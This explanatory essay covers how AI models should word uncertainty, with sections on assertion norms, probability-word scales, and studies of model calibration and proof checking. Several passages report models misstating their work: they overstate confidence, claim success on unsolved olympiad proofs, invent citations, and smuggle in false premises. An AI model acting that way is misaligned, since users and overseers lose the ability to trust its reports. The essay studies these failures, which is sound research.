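Askell and colleagues let Claude disagree with official scientific or government bodies when the evidence supports it. Such disagreement should be rare when a claim is empirically settled, because the experts' agreement is itself part of the evidence. The rules cover only sincere assertions. If a user asks for a persuasive essay, Claude may write "this policy will certainly fail" without vouching for it, since both Claude and the user know the essay is an exercise.

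The two companies' standards can lead to different answers. Suppose a model is 80% sure when the museum closes, and no hedge would change what the visitor does. OpenAI's rule of thumb allows the model to leave the hedge out, but Anthropic's does not, because readers take a flat assertion as certain and 80% is well short of that. A brief hedge resolves most such cases. For example, "I think it closes at six" meets both standards without inconveniencing the visitor.

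### Whether high confidence is enough

Under the threshold rule, a model may state any claim flatly if its confidence is high enough. Lotteries are a problem for this rule because many people object to saying "this ticket will lose", even when one ticket in ten million wins and the chance of losing is therefore 99.99999%, higher than every threshold above.

Williamson's knowledge rule explains the objection, because knowing the odds of a lottery isn't the same as knowing that a ticket will lose. The rule also forbids lucky guesses, so a model that states an invented birthday breaks it even if the date happens to be right.

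Critics reply with examples of claims that are well supported but false. Suppose a museum has just changed its closing time from six to five but hasn't updated its website. A model that reads the site and says "It closes at six" seems to have done nothing wrong, but nobody can know something false. Williamson answers that such a speaker has broken the rule but has a good excuse. An evaluator can likewise mark the claim as wrong and the wording as reasonable.

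Jennifer Lackey requires only that the claim be reasonable to believe and that the speaker assert it at least partly for that reason. One of her cases is a teacher whose religious faith keeps her from believing in evolution, but who knows the scientific evidence and teaches her pupils that modern humans evolved from an earlier species. Lackey holds that the teacher asserts this properly even though she doesn't believe it. Her rule suits language models because a designer can apply it without deciding whether a model has beliefs. It also permits the mistaken answer about the museum. The rule is weakest in the lottery case, because it seems reasonable to believe that the ticket will lose. A defender has to deny that or find some other fault with the assertion.

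Jason Stanley, like Vollet, requires certainty. If the standard for "certain" rises with the stakes, as Vollet allows, the museum's website is good enough for a visitor planning an afternoon, but not for somebody who must collect a passport from the museum's cloakroom before a flight. A standard that varies in this way fits the threshold rule well. But if a designer fixes the standard at its strictest, hardly any claim about the world qualifies, and the model has to hedge even the claim that Paris is in France.

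These disagreements affect how people should grade a model's answer more than how the model should word it. When it answers, a model can't distinguish a true claim from a false one with equally good support, so it should word its answer about the museum the same way under the knowledge rule and Lackey's rule. The choice of rule changes the grade only when somebody learns that the hours had changed.

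The lottery example does affect wording, because when a claim rests only on odds, the model should give the odds, however good they are. Adding "almost certainly" to "This number is prime" shows the reader that nobody has a proof. A model should therefore state a claim flatly only if it clears the threshold and has the right kind of support, such as a checked proof for a theorem or a reliable record for an opening time.

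### Probability words and their percentages

A model that hedges has to choose among "possibly", "probably" and dozens of other words. Two organisations whose readers make high-stakes decisions have published scales for choosing among them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave its authors a scale in a 2010 guidance note. US intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which dates from 2015.

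In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) built a third scale for models to learn from. They based it on a 2022 meta-analysis of how people interpret words that express degrees of certainty, rather than on an institution's decision. The table lines up the nearest equivalents.

| IPCC | ICD 203 | Eikema and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain: 99–100% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Certain: 90–100% |
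| Very likely: 90–100% | Very likely: 80–95% | Very likely: 80–90% |
| Likely: 66–100% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–70% |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Possible: 40–55% |
| Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 20–30% |
| Very unlikely: 0–10% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Almost impossible: 10–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Impossible: 0–10% |

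The IPCC allows a few extra terms, such as "extremely likely" for 95–100%. Eikema and colleagues use "quite likely" for 70–80% and "somewhat doubtful" for 30–40%.

These scales use the same words for different probabilities. A US intelligence analyst would call an event with an 85% chance "very likely", while a climate scientist would call it only "likely". At 60%, the analyst would call it "likely" and the climate scientist "about as likely as not". The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so an event with a 97% chance still counts as "likely", though authors should use the more precise term when they can.

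Eikema and colleagues' top category is too broad to justify stating an answer flatly. It lets a model call an answer "certain" at 91% confidence, when about one such answer in eleven would be wrong. That is far below the 99% confidence required for the ibuprofen question.

Both institutions let their writers state some claims without hedging. The IPCC's guidance allows a finding to be stated as fact, without a qualifier, when there is overwhelming evidence and understanding to support it. In 2021, for example, the IPCC called it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the climate. ICD 203's scale stops at 99%, but it is for judgements about uncertain events, so an analyst doesn't need it to report that an election took place.

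Readers don't necessarily follow a published scale. In 1951 US intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the work, had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

In a 2014 study across 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues found that people interpreted the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. "Very likely" suggested a lower probability than it should have, and "very unlikely" a higher one. When the sentence also gave the numerical range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", people's interpretations came closer to the official meaning.

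This counts against OpenAI's default that models should use conversational phrases and avoid percentages unless asked. The default makes sense for small doubts, where "I think" is enough and "83%" would suggest a precision the model doesn't have. But a reader deciding whether to insure a house against floods needs the number, or at least a range. A model can give both a phrase and a number, as in "Flooding is unlikely in any one year, at roughly 1 in 50."

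### How models use these words

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested whether models can put probabilities into words. They gave nine models sets of 100 probability estimates, as if from a forecasting program, and asked for two descriptions of each set. The first described how likely the event was, on a seven-term scale from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The second described how uncertain the forecast itself was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The estimates concerned six situations, including floods, cancer and restaurant recommendations.

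The main score, from 0 to 1, is higher when a model uses stronger words for higher numbers and uses the full range of words. On likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, the two Qwen3 models scored 0.78 and 0.70, and the rest scored lower. A model could score high even if all its words were slightly too strong, so the researchers also compared the models' choices with experts' percentages for each word. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average and the other models by 24 to 41. All the models tended to overstate how likely the event was, though GPT-5.4 did so only slightly.

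On uncertainty, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" regardless of the numbers. Giving the models the summary statistics didn't help, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble choosing the words, not doing the arithmetic.

That result probably makes the models look worse than they are. When the researchers measured uncertainty by the spread of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. Even the most scattered sets had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so a model had little reason to call any of them "completely uncertain", yet leaving words unused lowered its score. Still, 0.57 is well below 0.96, and the distinction matters to readers because a 30% chance of flooding estimated from a century of records deserves more trust than the same figure estimated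 from three years. The IPCC rates confidence in a finding separately from its likelihood, and ICD 203 forbids analysts to combine the two in one sentence.

Several of the weaker models also changed their choice of words with the subject, while GPT-5.4 hardly did. A 70% chance should get the same word whether it concerns a flood or a restaurant. When the stakes are higher, a model should need more confidence before it states a claim flatly, but if the stakes also change what "likely" means, the reader can't recover the probability.

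A model can describe a number in its prompt more easily than its own uncertainty. Eikema and colleagues asked three small open models factual questions and measured each model's confidence by how often its repeated answers agreed. They scored how well the wording matched that confidence, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is no relationship. With an ordinary prompt, the models scored 0.52 or 0.53. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the scores only to between 0.55 and 0.59, but further training raised them much more.

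An example from Eikema and colleagues shows how little a hedge can mean. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model OLMo2 13B named Bruce Beresford without hedging. When also prompted to express uncertainty, it named John Henderson "according to IMDb" and added that it couldn't confirm this with absolute certainty. The conflicting answers suggest that the model didn't know. The version the researchers trained to hedge wrote that it was "unlikely" that a third man was the director. That reflects the model's low confidence better, but it tells a reader who wants the director's name almost nothing. When a model's confidence is below the threshold for answering, "I don't know who directed it" is clearer.

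### Putting the hedge on the doubtful step

A hedge is most useful when it identifies what might be wrong. Suppose an answer depends on five independent steps, and the model is 99.9% sure of four of them but only 80% sure of the fifth. The chance that all five are right is $0.999^4\times0.8$, or about 80%. If the model writes "this answer is probably right", the reader has to check all five steps. If it writes "I'm not sure that step 3 holds when $x$ is negative", the reader can check just that step. If the step holds, the chance that the answer is right rises to 99.6%.

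In an example from OpenAI, a model that can't fully justify its solution to a competition maths problem reports the number it got, names the assumption it made and says it isn't sure the assumption is true. OpenAI still counts this response as slightly flawed because the answer is wrong, but a confident wrong solution breaks its guidance outright. So does "This question is too hard for me", which tells the reader nothing useful.

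When a model is unsure of a claim, it should say why, so that the reader knows what to check. OpenAI's sample phrases include "If my calculations are correct", after which a reader can redo the sum, and "If my information is up to date", after which a reader can look for a newer figure. The model should choose the phrase that fits the actual problem, because a reader who only redoes the sum won't discover that a population figure used in it is three years old.

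OpenAI lets a model put the qualifier next to the doubtful part or at the end of the answer. Putting it next to the doubtful part is usually better, because readers often copy a single sentence into an email or a report and would leave out a warning that came four paragraphs later. An end note works when the same doubt affects the whole answer, for example because every figure comes from one old survey.

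A model can sometimes remove doubt by making a less specific claim. When a model is unsure exactly how many species of large animals were lost in the last ice age, OpenAI prefers "100–150 species" to "127 species". Similarly, Kalai and colleagues note that a model unsure of the date of a birthday may still be sure that it is "sometime in autumn". If the model is 30% sure of September 30 but 98% sure of autumn, it may be sure enough to state the season flatly but not sure enough to give the date at all. This works only if the vaguer claim still answers the question, which "autumn" doesn't do for somebody who needs the date to order a birthday cake.

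### The case against hedging everything

A developer might prefer a model that hedges every sentence, because the model often doesn't know what is at stake for the reader, people notice confident mistakes more than needless caution, and nobody can call "this may be the case" false.

A hedge is informative only if some claims are stated without one. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, and the model is nearly certain of 18 and unsure of two. If it hedges only those two, the reader knows which claims to check. A reader who sees all 20 hedged would have to check every claim, and will probably check none.

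Needless hedges can also mislead. A reader of "DNA probably carries hereditary information" would wrongly conclude that biologists still have doubts. By the standard of Askell and colleagues, such underconfidence is a failure of calibration, just as overconfidence is.

They also reject the idea that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe, and list "hedge-everything" among the habits they don't want in Claude. They worry that if developers teach a model to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that doesn't serve the person, the model may learn more generally to protect itself at the user's expense. Training a model to hedge everything could plausibly have the same effect.

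Uncertainty about the stakes is a better argument for hedging, but it mainly supports hedging doubtful claims more readily. It gives little reason to hedge claims that are well above any reasonable confidence threshold. Developers can put general warnings in the interface, which is a better place for them than the answer. OpenAI points out that ChatGPT already shows a notice asking users to check important facts, so the model doesn't have to repeat it in every sentence.

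A programmer might ask whether 10,007 is prime and whether it would work as one of the secret primes in an encryption key. An over-hedged answer might read: "It seems that 10,007 may be prime, though I could be mistaken and prime numbers can be tricky. It might or might not suit your key, so you may wish to consult an expert."

A better answer is: "Yes, 10,007 is prime, because none of the 25 primes below 100 divides it. But it is far too small for an encryption key, because an attacker's computer could find it instantly by trying every small prime." Neither claim needs a hedge, so the model can give its reasons instead, and the programmer can check them.

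If a patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe with their blood-pressure tablets, "Yes, you can take them together" is over-confident. A better answer is: "That depends on which tablets you take. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make several common blood-pressure medicines less effective, and with some of them it can harm the kidneys. Please ask a pharmacist before you take it, or tell me the name of your tablets and I can be more specific." The general facts about ibuprofen are settled, so the model states them flatly. The doubt comes from one missing fact, the name of the tablets, which the patient can supply.

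## How far a model's own confidence can be trusted

To apply the thresholds for answering and hedging, a designer needs a measure of the model's confidence. There are four main ways to get one.

### Four ways to measure confidence

The easiest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it as a number. This adds only a few words to the answer and works with any model, but the number depends on how the designer asks. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, put the same questions to five small open-weight Qwen2.5 models in three formats. In the first, the model gave a number from 0 to 100. In the second, it chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". In the third, it could answer or pass, gaining 1 point for a right answer and losing 2 for a wrong one.

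The three formats did not measure the same thing, since they ranked the questions in different orders, with rank correlations of only 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. The models gave a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, yet declined to answer 27% of those questions when they could pass. With a penalty of 2 points for a wrong answer, a model should answer whenever it is more than two-thirds sure, so a model that was really 90% sure would always have answered.

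A second way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers match. Ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one answer. Disagreement can reveal guesses, because a model that makes up a birthday will probably make up a different one next time. The method misses errors that the model makes every time, such as repeating a popular misconception.

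The third way, P(True), is to show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and read off the probability the model gives to the word "true". This takes one short extra step, but it requires access to token probabilities, which developers of the leading reasoning models generally don't provide. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tried it on six open-weight chat models, asking about all four options of each multiple-choice question. The expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.29 for P(True), 0.61 for stated percentages and 0.50 for a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". P(True) can still be badly calibrated. Its ECE for Gemma 3 4B was 0.02 before chat training and 0.65 after it.

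P(True) differs from the probability of the answer's own tokens. Token probability is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct when the model reasons before it answers. Michael and colleagues point out that once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is very likely to come next, whether or not the reasoning was sound. In their tests, stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated than token probabilities, but *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work that found the opposite.

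The fourth way is to train a probe, a simple formula that uses a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) to predict whether its answer will be right. A probe takes very little compute to run, but the designer needs access to the activations and a set of questions with known answers. The probe may learn which topics are hard instead of anything about the model's state. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's ten answers would disagree. In half of their 24 tests, at the earliest layer where the probe worked, it did no better than a program that used only the words in the question.

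Ghosh and colleagues also compared three of these signals on the same 842 questions. They split the Brier score into parts, much as the formula for a constant forecast did earlier. If $a$ is the share of answers that are right, then approximately

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\text{calibration error}-\text{resolution}+a(1-a)$$

The first term is a squared version of the ECE. Resolution measures how much the accuracy in each confidence bin differs from the overall accuracy, so it is zero if a model gives every answer the same confidence.

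| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (five labels, recalibrated) | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the best expected calibration error (ECE) and the worst Brier score because, after recalibration, it mostly stayed near the overall accuracy of 28%. Agreement among sampled answers separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well. A designer who can generate ten samples should probably prefer agreement for short answers, though the largest model tested had only 7 billion parameters and larger ones may behave differently.

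### Forecasts for 100 open conjectures

These tests used questions with known answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested a much stronger model on questions that nobody had answered. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra for open problems that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, half of them little known and half better known. On August 12, 2026, the model listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. It gave each one a probability of success, then worked on all of them until September 1, with web search, computation and parallel copies of itself.

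Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 of the conjectures. Eight had solutions before the forecasts, including two that the model found while making the list. The other five had faulty or unclear statements, and the model "solved" two of those only because the wording left out a condition.

On the remaining 87, the model's mean forecast chance of success was 0.617, or about 54 successes. It resolved nine, a rate of 0.103. All nine have proofs in Lean, though some of these proofs assume geometric facts that Lean's library lacks.

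| Forecast | Conjectures | Mean forecast | Resolved | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |

The forecasts were far too high in every band. Their Brier score was 0.351. Forecasting 50% for every conjecture would have scored 0.25, and forecasting 10.3% for every one would have scored 0.093.

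But the ranking was useful for choosing which conjectures to try first. The AUROC was 0.714, where 0.5 is chance. The model resolved four of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of 0.75 or more (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%).

The model's working suggests why its forecasts were informative but too high. It often gave high forecasts to problems with some structure it could exploit, and that structure did make them easier. But it treated a promising reduction as if it were nearly a proof. It reduced the conjecture it had rated at 0.90 to a set of inequalities it couldn't prove, and another, rated at 0.85, to the signs of two numbers. Both conjectures remain open.

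The model in the study chose the problems and kept only those it rated at 50% or more, so nobody knows how it would do on problems it rated lower. This selection may also exaggerate the model's overconfidence, because even if a forecaster's errors cancel out over all open problems, its highest forecasts will include many that are too high by chance.

The evidence for the ranking is also weaker than the sample of 87 problems suggests. Khaitan and colleagues did not control how much effort the model spent on each conjecture, and if it worked harder on those it rated highly, its forecasts were partly self-fulfilling. Three of the nine successes were closely linked to each other, as were another two, leaving about six independent successes. When they allowed for such links, on a slightly larger set of 92 problems, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected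 from chance. The overconfidence is much better established, because no plausible grouping of the problems would explain the gap between the 54 successes forecast and the nine that occurred.

The study tested only the model's forecasts of whether it would find a proof. Judging whether a finished proof is right is a different task, so the results don't show how far to trust the model's claim that it has proved something.

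### Hard questions and easy ones

Models tend to be overconfident on hard questions, and open conjectures are an extreme case. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and found an average confidence of 88% but an accuracy of 79%. The overconfidence was on hard questions, and the models were underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

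Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval that varies the difficulty of a question without changing its kind. The test gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses their age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US government life tables give the true probability. For the 1-year margin, the models' confidence averaged 34.2% when the true chance was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, it averaged 80.5% when the true chance was 92.0%. Stated confidence therefore rose by only 46 points while the true chance rose by 82.

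The most likely explanation is statistical. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will change less than accuracy does as questions get harder, so it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, even if the model has no general bias towards either.

A question can be hard for one model and easy for another. On logic puzzles from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, o3 was right 97% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged 82%. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was right 36% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged 86%.

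The same model can also be right much more often on one kind of question than on another when it states the same confidence. On reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, GPT-4o's average confidence was 79% and it was right 93% of the time. Someone who saw only its stated confidence would have trusted its answers to logic questions more than its answers to reading questions, although the reading answers were far more reliable. An average over a mixed test can hide this, because overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones partly cancel out. Evaluators should therefore report calibration separately for each kind of question and level of difficulty.

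### Does reasoning help?

In the LifeEval test, the five reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, were better calibrated than the six chat models. Their average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models. Memory may explain part of this gap, since two of the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, clearly used figures from the life tables in about 71% of their answers.

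Two studies seem to disagree about how reasoning affects a model's calibration. The abstract of *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that training models to reason can improve their calibration.

Mei and colleagues tested two already trained models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On average across five benchmarks, calibration improved with effort. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points from low to high effort, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5 points. But calibration got worse on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions designed to be hard for language models, where extra reasoning raised confidence but hardly improved accuracy.

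Calibration also got worse on the questions that the models answered wrongly at every level of effort, with the ECE rising by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. That is a problem for a reader who receives one of those wrong answers, but it is weak evidence about calibration overall. When every answer in a group is wrong, any rise in confidence counts as an error, and the group leaves out all the questions on which the extra confidence was justified.

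Zeng and colleagues instead compared models trained in different ways. The table shows three that share the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The first had ordinary chat training, and the second learned from reasoning examples that a stronger model wrote. The third is the second after further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. AIME is a US mathematics competition. The last row shows how many factual questions, from SimpleQA and a similar test, each model declined to answer.

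| | Chat training | Reasoning examples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME accuracy | 9.7% | 65.7% | 51.3% |
| AIME ECE | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| AIME AUROC | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| SimpleQA ECE | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Factual questions declined | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |

Much of the first improvement on AIME comes from higher accuracy, because a model that always states high confidence becomes better calibrated when it is right more often. The second improvement can't have come from accuracy, which fell by 14 points while the ECE and AUROC improved. This suggests that reinforcement learning improved the model's stated confidence itself, at least in mathematics.

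On factual questions, the reasoning models mostly stopped declining to answer. Those trained on reasoning examples attempted many questions that the chat model had declined, and got only 3.7% of them right. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 did better, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.32 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.52 for its chat counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. However, R1 also declined far fewer questions than V3.

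The two studies therefore agree more than they first appear to. Reasoning improves calibration where it helps the model find the answer, as in mathematics and science, but can worsen it where the answer is an obscure fact that the model either remembers or doesn't. A designer can let a model think longer about a proof, but the model should look up a birthday it doesn't know. Both studies tested models from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

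Some researchers have looked for the source of models' overconfidence in the wording of their reasoning. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) found that phrases such as "looking options" were associated with higher confidence in one model and "double check" with lower. When they told nine models to avoid the phrases most associated with high confidence, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell in seven of them, though one model's accuracy dropped from 62% to 25%. When they told the models to use those phrases instead, the ECE also fell in five of the nine, so the phrases probably reflect confidence more than they cause it.

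### More confidence in its own answers

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who seems to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same question and answer, presenting the answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The models were more confident in answers presented as their own, by an average of 15.8 percentage points with P(True), 18.1 with stated percentages and 26.8 with the seven-step scale. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

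The researchers presented each question's four options in turn. Only one option was right, so most of the answers presented as the model's own were wrong, and the model's confidence in the four should have added up to 100%. It added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, depending on the method, and to between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. The effect was smaller but still present on arithmetic problems and on questions without listed options.

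Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model implicitly trusts an answer because the answer appears to be its own. The wording may also contribute, because one prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". Either way, the designer can easily reduce the overconfidence by pasting the model's answer into a new user message and asking how likely it is to be right. Some overconfidence remains, since the totals were still 135% or more. The researchers didn't report whether this method improves the ranking.

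Asking a model to assess its answer in a separate step improves calibration for some models and worsens it for others. Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh session and asked it to find flaws and rate the answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. Zeng and colleagues had models answer first and rate their confidence in a second message. Expected calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.29 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on AIME but rose from 0.32 to 0.55 for DeepSeek-R1 on SimpleQA. Designers therefore have to test such a prompt on the model they plan to use.

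### Accuracy signals that don't reach the stated number

A model's activations can contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence leaves out. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had a Qwen model answer each question 50 times and trained a probe on its activations to predict how often it was right. The probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with the model's accuracy, although the prompt never mentioned confidence.

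A second probe was trained to predict the confidence that the model would state. Each probe uses one direction in the model's activations, and the two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes a similar separation between the direction that predicts whether an answer is correct and the one that predicts whether the model will stand by it or abstain.

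Perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they may seem. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. Readings along perpendicular directions can also be correlated. A better test is to use the internal signal. Miao and Ungar read the model's internal estimate of its accuracy and adjusted its activations to move the stated confidence towards that estimate. They report that this improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

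How a designer asks for confidence also matters. When the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated itself in the same response, they pointed partly in opposite directions, with a cosine as low as −0.63. This is a reason to ask for confidence separately, although the mixed results from second messages show that doing so isn't enough by itself.

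Probing a model's activations doesn't always reveal much about whether its answers are right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, probes could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), adding a probe to stated confidence, token probabilities and other signals raised the AUROC for predicting whether a model's second answer would be right only from 0.915 to 0.934. Most designers who use a commercial model can't see its activations, so they have to work with what it states.

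### How to use a stated confidence

A system's designer can recalibrate the model's stated confidence using similar past questions. The designer collects questions with known answers, puts them to the same model with the same prompt, and groups the answers by stated confidence. If answers marked "90%" were right 70% of the time, the system treats a new "90%" as 70%. The results of Ghosh and colleagues and the hard-easy effect show why the questions and the prompt have to match those the system will use. A correction based on reading questions would have made GPT-4o's confidence in its answers to logic questions even more misleading.

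Recalibration can make a model's forecasts more accurate, but it can't make the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The model resolved 3 of the 61 conjectures it had rated below 0.70 and 6 of the 26 it had rated at 0.70 or above. Replacing the original forecasts with these success rates, 5% and 23%, lowers the Brier score from 0.351 to 0.086. This slightly overstates the benefit, because the new forecasts are tested on the same 87 conjectures used to set them. Most of the improvement comes from lowering the forecasts, since giving every conjecture the overall success rate of 10.3% lowers the score to 0.093.

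Recalibration needs a lot of data when the stakes are high. In the ibuprofen example, the model had to be about 99% sure to answer without a hedge. To show with 95% statistical confidence that answers in one band of stated confidence are right at least 99% of the time, a designer needs about 300 past answers in that band, all correct, because $0.99^{300}\approx0.05$. Few designers will have that many for one kind of medical question, so a stated "99%" rarely justifies an unhedged answer.

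If there are no comparable past questions, the designer can ignore the values of the model's confidence scores and use only their order. A reader with time to check five of an answer's 20 claims should start with the five the model was least confident about. A mathematician choosing which conjectures to give a model should start with those it rates highest. Ranking works only if it is better than chance and the model's confidence varies. If the model states 95% for all 20 claims, the designer can ask the question several times and first check the claims that change between answers.

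## Checking a proof written in ordinary language

A proof written by a model is more useful to the reader than a stated confidence, because anyone who can follow the proof can check it. Until someone has checked it, an informal proof is weak evidence for the claim. Models write wrong proofs in the same orderly, confident style as correct ones, and a long proof has many steps that could contain a mistake.

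Suppose a proof has 30 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.99. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the proof, the whole proof is right with probability $0.99^{30}\approx0.74$. Raising that to 0.99 would require a probability of about 0.9997 at each step.

Errors often cluster, since a model that misreads a definition may get several steps wrong at once. Clustering helps a little, because the same number of errors then affects fewer proofs. If each of 30 steps has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 30 are right is between $1-30\times0.01=0.70$ and 0.99, however the errors are distributed.

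### A wrong proof and its faults

Here is a short wrong proof that if $p$ is prime, then $2^p-1$ is prime.

1. For $p=2$, 3, 5 and 7, $2^p-1$ is 3, 7, 31 and 127. All four are prime, so the pattern is clear.
2. By a classical theorem of Lucas, every divisor of $2^p-1$ has the form $2^d-1$, where $d$ divides $p$.
3. Since $p$ is prime, $d$ is 1 or $p$.
4. The only divisors of $2^p-1$ are therefore 1 and itself, so it is prime.

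Step 1 gives examples instead of a proof. Steps 3 and 4 follow correctly from step 2, but step 2 is false. It reverses the true theorem that if $d$ divides $p$, then $2^d-1$ divides $2^p-1$. Édouard Lucas, who studied these numbers in the 19th century, can't have proved the false version, so the citation is invented. The next prime after 7 refutes both step 2 and the conclusion, since $2^{11}-1=2047=23\times89$, and neither 23 nor 89 is one less than a power of 2.

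Suppose the model uses steps 2 to 4 to argue only that $2^{13}-1$ is prime. This conclusion is true, so it has no counterexample, but the proof is as flawed as before. A reviewer therefore has to test the steps as well as the conclusion.

Real models make the same mistakes. In *Proof or Bluff*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 11 models' attempts at the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a high-school competition that requires full proofs. The models often assumed that a pattern in small cases held in general. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro frequently invented citations, and OpenAI's o3-mini skipped essential steps by calling them "trivial".

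An unsupported premise can be harder to spot than an invented citation, because there is no reference to look up. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) calls this "premise smuggling". In one example, the mathematician Martin Hairer had asked whether a certain probability measure from quantum field theory is equivalent to a shifted copy of itself, meaning that the two agree on which events have probability zero. The right answer is no. Gemini 2.5 Flash asserted that the measure is equivalent to a simpler one, called this "a fundamental result", and used valid reasoning to deduce the wrong answer from it. The assertion is false in three dimensions, which is what the question was testing.

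Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined eight proofs by the same model and found at least one such premise in all eight. A program that searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", and asked a second model about each one, caught only four. In most of the others, the model had applied a real theorem or formula where its conditions didn't hold, without using any such phrase. Checking citations would not have helped much either, because none of the 22 citations was confirmed to be invented. The sample is tiny and the model was not a leading one, but the result is a reason not to rely on a citation check alone.

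They also describe two faults that a reader can miss even when every line looks right. The first is that the model solves an easier problem than the one given. Lauren Williams asked for a random process with a particular long-run distribution and ruled out processes built from that distribution, but the model built one from it anyway. The second is that the parts of a proof don't fit together. A model smoothed a surface near each of its corners but never checked that the smoothed patches were compatible where they overlapped.

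### The record from 2025 to 2026

In the olympiad study, the best model scored 30%, and seven of the 11 scored below 5%. Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed success. Exceptions included two attempts in which OpenAI's o3 said it couldn't produce a rigorous solution.

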